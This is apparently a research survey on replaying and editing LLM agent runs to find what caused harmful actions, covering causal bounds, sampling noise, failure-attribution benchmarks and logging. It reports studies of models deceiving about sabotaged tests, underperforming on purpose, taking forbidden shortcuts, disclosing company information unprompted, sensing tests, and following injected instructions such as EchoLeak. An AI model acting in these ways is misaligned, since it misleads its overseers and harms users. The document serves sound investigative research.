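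Extra information can sometimes narrow the bounds. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) does this with measurements that divide the cases into groups. Suppose that 60% and 15% are averages over all six copies. Three copies delete the directory in 90% of runs with the note and 30% without it, while the other three do so in 30% and 0%. PN is then between 0.67 and 0.78 for the first three and exactly 1 for the other three. Weighting each group by its number of deletions gives 0.75 to 0.83 overall, compared with 0.75 to 1 without the grouping. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

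Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much a second kind of data can add. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound of only 0.125. Outside the trial, where patients choose whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users' deaths account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. A company with a large fleet of agents could combine replays with records of which agents chose to open the shared file.

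### Keeping the same luck

Judea Pearl's method for questions about a single case has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the hidden randomness from what actually happened.
2. *Action*: change the input.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome with the same randomness.

An ordinary replay skips abduction, the step of inferring the original run's hidden randomness, and draws new random numbers. For a language model on a deterministic server, the hidden randomness consists of the numbers used to choose tokens. Investigators don't have to infer these numbers if the company recorded them, or recorded the seed and how the software used it.

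The log check by Karvonen and colleagues relied on *Gumbel-max sampling*, which adds a random number to each token's score. The name comes from the distribution of those numbers. The software draws u evenly between 0 and 1 for each token and converts it to

g = −ln(−ln u)

so a u of 0.74 becomes a g of about 1.20. It then picks the token with the largest ln p + g, where p is the token's probability.

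Suppose the agent deletes release-old only if its next token is "Remove". With the note, the probabilities of "Remove", "Check" and "List" are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Without it, they are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70.

| Token | ln p with the note | ln p without it | Random number g | Total with the note | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | −0.51 | −1.90 | 1.20 | **0.69** | −0.70 |
| Check | −1.05 | −1.90 | 0.30 | −0.75 | −1.60 |
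| List | −3.00 | −0.36 | 0.50 | −2.50 | **0.14** |

With these random numbers, the agent picks "Remove" if it has seen the note and "List" if it hasn't, so this deletion depended on the note. If the number for "Remove" had been 2.60, its total would have been 2.09 with the note and 0.70 without it. The agent would have picked "Remove" both times, so it would have deleted the directory even without the note.

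### From patients to language models

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used this idea to examine a new automated policy for treating sepsis. They had 1,000 simulated patient histories and a model of how patients respond to treatment. Standard evaluations wrongly rated the new policy above the existing one. Keeping each patient's luck fixed, they recomputed what would have happened under the new policy and picked out the patients who had died but, according to the model, would have lived. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no data on glucose, so it had predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactuals helped find this flaw, but they were no more accurate than the model.

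Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the method to text. They saved the state of the random-number generator at every token and reused the saved states after an edit. In one test, they took a model's story about a Captain Lyra and changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random numbers, and stayed the same for longer when they reused the old ones. Even with the old numbers, Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. Across 2,000 questions and two models, reusing the numbers kept the text closer to the original on average.

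Often nobody has saved the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) shows how to draw plausible ones from the finished text and the model's scores. At each position, the method draws a total for the recorded token, then lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the scores leaves a set of random numbers that would have produced the recorded token. Many sets would do so, and they can lead to different counterfactuals. In the three-token example, about a quarter of them would produce "Remove" again without the note. Investigators would therefore get a PN of 0.75 but still not know whether the original run would have produced "Remove" without the note.

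Others have since used shared or recovered random numbers for different purposes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two models the same random numbers to compare them, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered numbers to control how closely a rewritten text resembles the original.

An agent's surroundings can also vary randomly. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures a mobile network and reports the results. To predict what a different instruction would have led to, they reused the model's random numbers and trained a separate neural network to infer the mobile network's conditions from its recorded behaviour. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a new run on the original system. That system was an emulator,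 so they could find the true answer by repeating its seed. The agent also took only one round of action, far fewer than a copy managing a server would take.

### A different sampler can reverse the answer

The customer-support example at the start used *inverse transform sampling*, which lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains a single random number. It gives every token the same probability as Gumbel-max sampling does. But the counterfactual depends on the order of the tokens, which is arbitrary:

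| Order of tokens | Stretch for "Remove" with the note | Stretch for "Remove" without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, Check, List | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.75 |
| List, Remove, Check | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 1 |

If the random number is 0.10 and "Remove" is listed first, the agent deletes the directory whether or not it sees the note. If "List" is first, the agent deletes it only if it sees the note. Replays with fresh draws can't show which order is right, however many are run, because both orders give deletion rates of 60% and 15%.

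Oberst and Sontag prefer Gumbel-max sampling for a property they call *counterfactual stability*, which means that an edit can change the chosen token only to one whose probability has risen relative to the original token's. In the example, removing the note lowers the probability of "Remove" relative to both alternatives. A run that didn't produce "Remove" with the note therefore can't produce it without the note, so PN equals its lower bound, 0.75.

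This convention is reasonable, but there are others. Ravfogel and colleagues show that Gumbel noise is the only choice if a model has more than two options and adds independent random numbers from one distribution to fixed scores. They acknowledge that other mechanisms satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues cite later work arguing that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

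If investigators know which sampler the server used, they can work out what that software would have produced. But if the verdict could change with the order of a token list, it is a weak basis for blaming whoever wrote the note.

### When the texts no longer line up

Sharing random numbers between the original run and the replay is most informative for the first choice after the edit. Suppose the agent wrote 40 tokens before its next tool call in the original run and writes 43 in the replay. If the software takes all its random numbers from one stream, the next turn starts three numbers further along the stream, and every later choice gets a different number than it did in the original run.

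In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) deal with this by assigning random numbers to each turn, line and position within the line, so a longer turn doesn't shift the numbers for the next one. They used the method to train agents that search for answers, comparing each run with a twin that made one different decision. Their estimates wrongly credited a harmful decision or penalised a helpful one 21.7% of the time when the two runs used independent random numbers, and 6.9% of the time when they shared them. The search tool always returned the same results for the same query, which a live server may not do.

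Even with this numbering, small differences add up. Surio and colleagues prove that if the next-token probabilities differ by at most ε at each of L positions while the texts still agree, the two texts stay identical with a probability of at least

((1 − ε) / (1 + ε))ᴸ

Here ε is the total probability that would have to move from some tokens to others. If ε is 1% and L is 100, the guaranteed chance is only about 14%. The actual chance may be higher, but an agent can easily write thousands of tokens after reading a file.

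Once the wording differs, the random number that helped to select "delete" might help to select "the" at the same position. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that even identical tokens can mean different things. In their example, an agent in a game picks option 2, to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to confront a lion. Reusing the random numbers favours option 2 again, although the agent's first choice was cautious.

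They propose preserving the meaning of the choice, for example whether it was cautious or bold. When they altered a model to change the gender in 250 short biographies, their method changed the most likely profession in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for shared random numbers. For the seven servers, investigators could use categories such as "checks before deleting" and "deletes without checking". But someone has to choose the categories, and different categories could give a different answer.

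Shah leaves shared random numbers for a future refinement because they are hard to use once contexts diverge. Hosted models add another obstacle because customers usually can't control the random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't compare single runs exactly on the hosted service they tried, and they warn that the same may be true of other hosted services.

Poor alignment does much less harm when investigators only want rates. Surio and colleagues prove that the average difference between paired runs remains correct however badly the random numbers line up. Good alignment just reduces the noise:

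variance with shared numbers = (1 − ρ) × variance with independent numbers

Here ρ measures how closely the paired outcomes agree. When ρ is 0.5, half as many pairs are enough for the same precision as when it is 0. Simulation researchers call this technique *common random numbers*.

### Assigning blame and choosing a fix

Claims about a single run matter most when someone may be held responsible for its outcome. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the harm would not have occurred but for the doctor's error. A customer seeking compensation for the deleted directory might similarly have to show that it would not have been deleted but for the note.

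The bounds may be enough for that. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a cause to at least double the risk, which puts PN at 0.5 or more if the comparison is fair. The note quadruples the rate of deletion, so its PN of at least 0.75 would meet a "more probable than not" standard, but not one that allowed only a 5% chance of error. If all six copies had the same rates, the note would have been necessary for at least 4.5 of the six deletions on average, but the investigators couldn't say which ones.

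A low PN doesn't rule out the note as a cause, however, because a backup, such as a second note, could have produced the same outcome without it. Tian and Pearl call PN too crude for cases with several stages, where the path from cause to outcome matters.

The company needs only the deletion rates to choose a fix. If screening the shared file would cut the rate from 60% to 15%, and clarifying the instruction would cut it to 10%, the company can compare the two fixes without knowing what any particular copy would have done.

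## What have replay and removal experiments found that reading logs did not?

A company could avoid paying for replays if an experienced reader or a capable model could find the cause of the damage in the log. Researchers have measured how well such readers do. They have also edited steps, messages and whole histories and let models continue from them, and the results often differ from what one would expect from the logs.

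### Naming the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, whose logs record failed runs by teams of agents. A reader has to name the agent responsible and the faulty step. The method that was best at naming the step got it right about 14% of the time and named the right agent 53.5% of the time. Some other methods did worse than random guessing.

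Specialised methods have improved since then, and the best published results are now about 52% on the benchmark's shorter, automatically generated logs and 28% on its longer, hand-built ones. Just asking a model still works poorly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models weren't consistently better at this task, and that commercial models were only modestly ahead of much smaller open ones on the hand-built logs.

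### Always blaming the last step

A high score doesn't necessarily show that a method can analyze a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failures from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the log, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

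It works because most of these agents failed by giving up. An agent might, for example, hand the customer over to a human without changing the booking. Nothing it did made success impossible, so the run has no decisive step. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to find which failures had a decisive step. They re-applied the agent's changes to the database one at a time and checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final result. Suppose an agent should change a customer's seat but cancels the booking at step 6. If the correct actions can no longer give the customer the new seat, step 6 is decisive. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. It usually fell around the middle of the run, and rules that picked a step by its position did little better than guessing.

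The shortcut is much weaker on other benchmarks. This table compares the best rule that uses only a step's position with the best content-reading method in their main comparison.

| Failed runs | Best position rule | Rule correct | Content-reading method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, Llama-3.1-8B | Last step | 96% | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-8B | Last step | 88% | 53% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-70B | Last step | 67% | 31% |
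| τ-bench airline, Qwen2.5-7B | Last step | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, automatically generated | First step | 16% | 30% |
| Who&When, hand-built | Last step | 12% | 17% |

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the rule's score from the method's. One published method scores 52% on the automatically generated Who&When logs, 36 points more than the rule, so some methods clearly do benefit from reading the log.

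Readers and labels disagree partly because they define the mistake differently. One model that judged the airline runs agreed with the labels 41% of the time for the smaller Llama agent and 5% for the larger one. When the researchers told it to identify the mistake as the point where an agent gave up, agreement rose to 85% and 31%. The model could find that point, but without the instruction it had picked an earlier cause.

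The share of failures with a decisive step also varies widely, from 0% to 87.4% across all the benchmarks tested. For the same agent, it was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on shop tasks. These replays used scripted correct actions and never re-ran the agent, so they show when success became impossible, which can be long after it became unlikely for the agent.

### Errors that give themselves away

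*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, gets its labels by experiment. Its software replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs covering text, images and video. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an injected error only if it turned a success into a failure, so the label points to a step that the software actually changed.

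Some methods now do very well on it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum. But Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that some of the injected errors are easy to recognise without understanding the run. They trained a simple word-based classifier that processed each step separately, so it couldn't check a claim against earlier steps. Using only the agents' reasoning, it found the error in all 311 runs of one agent system and 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the complete logs of the 311 runs and scored only 56–59%.

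In those 311 runs, the injection process had also left an accidental clue, because the log contained no reasoning after the error. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored 99.7–100%. When the researchers filled the gap with plausible reasoning and left the error in place, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

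Real mistakes don't come with such clues. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two groups had different kinds of tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but a company should be wary of a log reader that has done well only on injected errors.

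### A common route is not necessarily a dangerous one

Reading thousands of logs doesn't solve the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to learn from 24,000 finished runs which route malicious content takes when it leads an agent to do something unsafe. The content had arrived in a service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous.

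After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, the estimated odds of success were 1.15 times as high through a service's response as through local files. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could have been more dangerous.

### Four systems that test a suspected step

Several systems test a suspected step by changing it and checking what happens. *AgenTracer* (2025) and *DoVer* (2025) do this for teams of agents, and *CausalFlow* does it for single agents. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for mistakes that produced no error message.

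| System | What it changes | How the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | It replaces an agent's action with correct guidance | It generates the run again |
| DoVer | It edits a plan or message that the log made it suspect | It resumes from a saved checkpoint |
| CausalFlow | It tries three corrected versions of a step | It re-runs the later steps if it can, and otherwise has a model predict the outcome |
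| REFLECT | It adds a message that corrects the suspected mistake | It re-runs the agent from the recorded conversation |

AgenTracer used its tests to label more than 2,000 failures, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them to read logs. *AgenTracer* reports that this model beat much larger commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. However, the labels may not be entirely reliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp relay a criticism from Who&When Pro that regenerating the whole run can also change the steps before the edit, in which case the corrected action may not be what made the run succeed.

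CausalFlow turned 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) into successes by correcting one step. On two web-search benchmarks, which account for 181 of those repairs, a model judged what would have happened, and nothing was re-run. People checked 30 repairs from each of the two and confirmed 90.9% on one and 86.2% on the other.

The larger worry about *CausalFlow* is that the model proposing corrections could see the right answer. It was told not to use the answer directly, but when the researchers withheld the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 points on one web-search benchmark and 6 points on the other. A correction that contains the answer can make a run succeed regardless of what went wrong. On programming tasks, where withholding the answer did not lower the repair rate, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a method that asked the model to revise its own program repaired 80.3%. A successful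 repair is useful to a developer, but it may not reverse the original cause of the failure.

DoVer treats a diagnosis from the log as a hypothesis and tests it. This can catch a wrong diagnosis, but it can't find a cause that the log's reader missed, because DoVer doesn't test inputs that the reader never suspected. It also needs agent software that can save and restore checkpoints.

If REFLECT's correction turns the failure into a success, it compares the two runs to make its final diagnosis of which step caused the failure. Lin and colleagues report that, on all four of their benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model. But they re-ran the corrected agents at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, so the difference in temperature could explain part of any gap between the two groups. Lin and colleagues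 also don't explain how they restored the agent's earlier state.

None of the four papers reported a replay agreement rate. ReplayRCA and Causal Agent Replay repeat each continuation several times, so a lucky recovery is less likely to distort their results.

### Replacing one earlier answer

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether conversations have the single turning point that readers of logs often look for. They had already blanked out all of a model's earlier replies at once. In this test, they replaced the replies one at a time with the word "Acknowledged". After each replacement, they sent the user's remaining messages as recorded and let the model write its later replies again.

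They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done badly when the user revealed the task in pieces, although the same model had done well when given the whole task at once. In 151 of them (63.7%), replacing at least one reply improved the result. In 100 of those 151, more than one replacement helped, so there was often no single turning point. On average, 31.5% of the replies in a conversation improved the result when replaced, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the effect of replacing it.

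These figures probably overstate how often a single reply caused the failure. The researchers ran no placebo replays, and each conversation had about six chances to recover by luck. If each re-run had a 5% chance of recovering by luck, about 26% of the conversations would recover at least once.

Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice at temperature 0. For 43 of them (71.7%), the result was the same in all three runs (helped, harmed or made no difference).

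### A long history of betrayal

A log can also contain two possible causes that always occur together. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see.

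In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, players cooperated less when they could see more of the past. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. The longer text might have confused the model or shown it more old betrayals. Reading the logs can't show which explanation is right, because a longer history normally contains more betrayals.

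To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced most of it with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% when only two of the 80 rounds were real, so the length of the history can't have been the main problem for that model. Weaker models improved less. Because the edit changed almost everything the model knew about its partner, it doesn't show which rounds had mattered.

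Models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term benefits in their reasoning, which may have caused their cooperation or just reflected it. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of such reasoning from one game, and with 80 rounds of history its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across four games. This supports a causal role for the reasoning, but not conclusively, because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation and the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

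### Why did the model do something suspicious?

Finding the step where an agent misbehaved doesn't show why it did so. An agent that puts a bug in monitoring software might be trying to escape oversight, or it might have misunderstood the task. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, call telling such cases apart *model forensics*. In 2026, they built test environments in which models reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests, took forbidden shortcuts or deliberately underperformed.

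In one environment, a model has to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the main customer uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Singh and Kroiz read its reasoning to list possible motives for the warning, then edited the files and instructions to remove those motives.

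| Change | Runs in which the model disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review replaced with routine material | 0% |
| Ethical concerns removed | 35% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |
| Email goes to the company's board | 88% |
| Email goes to a reporter | 29% |
| Email goes to a regulator | 23% |
| Email goes to landlords | 11% |

Ethical concerns had about three times the effect of any other single motive, but the model gave another reason more often, so a reader who counted the stated reasons would have ranked the motives wrongly. Ethics can't fully explain the model's behavior, since it was much more open with the board than with a regulator who could act on the abuse. Singh and Kroiz conclude that whether the recipient had a financial stake in the company also mattered.

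The effect of some motives appeared only when the researchers removed others. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate after they removed several stronger motives.

Other suspicious acts had more innocent causes. *Model Incrimination*, which applies the same approach to six environments, traces shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking to a general preference for easier options. The researchers looked for signs that the model thought it was defying the user and found none, but they don't rule out the possibility because other features of the experiment could have hidden such signs.

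Singh and Kroiz traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to its tendency to stay consistent with its apparent earlier behaviour, which they had written themselves. None of the other models they studied reacted this way. The finding is directly relevant to agents that share a model.

A note from another copy of itself might have a similar effect on an agent if it treats the writer's decision as its own. Investigators could test this on the seven servers by attributing the note to a different model without changing the wording. If deletions then fell, the shared identity would be part of how the behaviour spread, and fixing the vague instruction would not remove that influence.

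### Can't some edit always make the behaviour disappear?

One objection to these experiments is that someone who tries enough edits will eventually find one that stops the behaviour. For example, replacing the entire legal review stopped the disclosures, but this showed only that the model was reacting to something in the review. An edit can also work for an unintended reason, such as making the task look less serious.

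Singh and Kroiz accept that it is often unclear what an edit has changed, so they look for agreement between methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way rather than relying on a single successful edit. Changing the recipient is a useful check on the ethical explanation because it leaves the content of the legal review unchanged.

Another safeguard is to check whether an explanation predicts the result of an untried edit. If the vague instruction caused the deletions, a second clarification, worded differently, should also prevent them. If only one wording works, the effect probably comes from that wording rather than from the added clarity.

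### Reading the model's internal activity

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a large test of such predictions. Their system, CHIVE, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. It edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
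4. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma made a coding error that the investigator blamed on misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. CHIVE's written explanations are often persuasive, but the researchers don't assume they are correct and use only the measured effects of the edits.

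They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools that translate the target model's *activations*, the numbers that model computes internally, into a readable form. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model.

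The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but they almost never showed that one had caused the other. In the coding case, a tool helped by indicating that the model was probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the tools missed the cause or identified the wrong one, which cancelled out such gains.

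Karvonen and colleagues warn against dismissing the tools altogether. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, and a more elaborate one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave a clearer internal trace. Investigators may also want to know what a model believed at the time, which editing a prompt can't show directly. But the researchers think the tools' output should count only as suggestive evidence that one thing caused another.

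Training on CHIVE's results helped more. Two Qwen models were trained to predict how edits would change their own answers. Both became much better at judging whether removing a hint would change an answer, even though their training had included no hints. Such a model could help investigators decide which edits to try first.

CHIVE is best at finding large effects, because with 30 answers to each version of a prompt and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points.

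### From test environments to deployed agents

The exact percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to deployed agents. Researchers often chose cases where the behaviour was common or the failure was clear. They could also start each test from scratch. CHIVE, for example, has no server to restore, and researchers can repeat a prompt as often as they like.

Many of the tests also had a correct answer that a program could check, such as the solution to a maths problem or the right entries in a database. A company investigating a harmful act may first have to decide what the agent should have done, and different answers could lead it to blame different steps.

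The causes can be specific to one model. In the funding-email environment, DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed the problem, but Kimi K2.5 disclosed it in most runs. This is another reason for the seven-server company to replay the same model and version that deleted the directory.

A replayed agent may also notice that something is artificial. Kimi K2.5 wrote that the funding email might be a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. That is reassuring for this model and task, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. On the seven servers, a mail server that never delivers anything could make an agent suspicious. Leaving the same artificial features in the placebo runs makes the comparison fair, but a cautious agent may delete the directory so rarely in every arm that the note's effect can't be detected.

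## Which records must be kept for a later replay?

A transcript may be enough to follow an episode, but a replay needs more information, much of which is lost unless someone saves it at the time. Researchers can choose what to record before an experiment begins, whereas a company whose agents have already deleted something has only what it happened to save.

### What each record makes possible

| Record | Reading the episode | Distributional replay | Exact replay |
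|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, tool calls and tool results | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Hidden reasoning | Useful | Needed if it stays in the context | Needed if it stays in the context |
| Summaries that replaced earlier text | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Model version and sampling settings | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| Chat template | No | Needed if the operator runs the model | Needed if only the text survives |
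| Exact tokens | No | Useful | Needed |
| Seed | No | No | Needed if the agent sampled its tokens |
| Serving configuration (hardware, software, batch sizes) | No | Useful | Needed |
| Server snapshots, or a clean copy and every command | No | Needed | Needed |
| Clock readings | Useful | Needed if anything depends on the time | Needed if anything depends on the time |
| Random-number positions | No | Useful | Needed if a tool uses random numbers |
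| Versions and authors of shared items | Useful | Needed to test a shared input | Needed to test a shared input |

A transcript usually leaves out the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the definitions of what each tool does. Both are in the context at every step, so a replay without them would test a different agent. Transcripts usually omit hidden reasoning too, and a replay needs it if the service feeds it back to the model at later steps.

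When the agent's software shortens a long context, the model continues from a summary, so the prefix has to contain that summary. The text it replaced is worth keeping too, because without it nobody can compare continuations from the summary with continuations from a less shortened history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Min and colleagues made this comparison at 590 points where the software had just shortened the context. At each point, they ran the same number of continuations, three to five, from both versions.

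Exact tokens matter because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "release-old" as "rel" and "ease-old", while the software that turns stored text back into tokens produces "release" and "-old". The different tokens change the model's calculations, which usually makes little difference to rates but can spoil an exact replay.

The operator should save both the model name in the request and the name returned with each reply, because a provider may change the model behind a name. An exact replay also needs the serving configuration, including the batch size at each step unless the server ran in a batch-invariant mode.

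The records of the agent's surroundings include random-number positions, which are easy to forget. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored snapshots diverged from the live run because they omitted these positions.

### Which version of the note did each copy read?

Testing a shared input requires four facts that ordinary logs often lack: which version of the item each agent read, when the agent read it, who wrote that version, and whether the text was still in the agent's context when it acted.

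Investigators need the version to know what to leave in place in the placebo arm and what to remove in the other. The time shows whether the agent read the item before or after the harmful action. The author matters because the same words can have different effects depending on their source, and a file's own history won't identify the author if all seven copies log in under one account. An item can also be missing from the context when the agent acts, because the software may have passed on only the first few hundred lines of a long file or replaced the note with a summary.

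Suppose the entry about release-old went through three versions:

| Version | Time | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04 | Copy 1 | "release-old is left over from the last version. Safe to delete, frees 40 GB." |
| 2 | 10:19 | Copy 3 | The same, followed by "Confirmed, release-old is unused." |
| 3 | 10:58 | Copy 7 | "release-old deleted on all servers, 280 GB freed." |

Copies 2 and 3 read version 1 before deleting the directory, and copies 4 to 7 read version 2. Copy 7 then tidied the file.

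If the company logged each file access without the text it returned, and kept only the final file, investigators would have a sentence that no copy had read before deleting the directory. They couldn't use that sentence in a placebo arm, because it would tell the agent that every other copy had already deleted the directory, which might be more persuasive than the original note. They also wouldn't know that copies 4 to 7 had read a confirmation, which they would need to remove along with the first note.

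The investigators could still replay a copy without the note. If it kept deleting the directory, the instruction would evidently be enough to cause the deletion. But if deletions were rare, they couldn't tell whether the missing note was the reason, because they would have no placebo runs for comparison.

Preventing this takes very little storage. Whenever the file changes, the software saves the new text once and calculates its hash. Each time an agent reads the file, the software logs only the hash, the time, the agent's identity and which part of the file it passed to the agent. The company should do this for every item that several agents can read, since it can't know in advance which one will matter. The records of the July 2026 message-board incident also have gaps, and that incident involved far more agents and messages.

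### What incident investigators ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to work out why an agent caused harm. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
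|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, temperature, seed and links to public documentation | Technical documentation, a log of changes, and a secure way to use the same model version and software |
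| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | Attempted actions, replies and errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The tool's state is the item a transcript is most likely to miss. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser. Its log may consist of screenshots, which don't show whether someone accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

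Ezell and colleagues also discuss EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They wanted the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

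A company that kept everything on the list could probably run distributional replays of a single agent. The list is incomplete for a fleet because it covers what each tool returned, which would include the note, but not the history of versions and authors of shared items.

### What ordinary logging captures

Many companies use OpenTelemetry, a free standard that different monitoring products can read, to record what their software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what to record about each model call. The standard fields include the requested model, the model that replied, the temperature, any seed in the request, and the number of input tokens that came from a cache. The cached token count is useful because caching can change a model's answers.

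By default, however, the log contains none of the text. The operator has to switch on recording of the system prompt, messages, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry leaves this off because the material is often sensitive and expensive to store. For live systems where either is a concern, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the log. Logging software may also shorten long messages, so the recorded context can be incomplete even when recording is switched on.

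Even with every logging option switched on, the log may not show exactly what the agent read. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the record of each document retrieved from a search system should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits a document without changing its identifier, the log will look the same for both versions.

These conventions are still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August. Agent frameworks also differ in how closely they follow the conventions. According to Arize, a monitoring company, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI Studio produce records in this form directly. A forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, says that Vercel's AI SDK saves prompts, replies and tool lists under its own field names,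 which other monitoring tools can't extract without an adapter. Investigators can convert field names later, so this is a smaller problem than missing text, which they can't recover.

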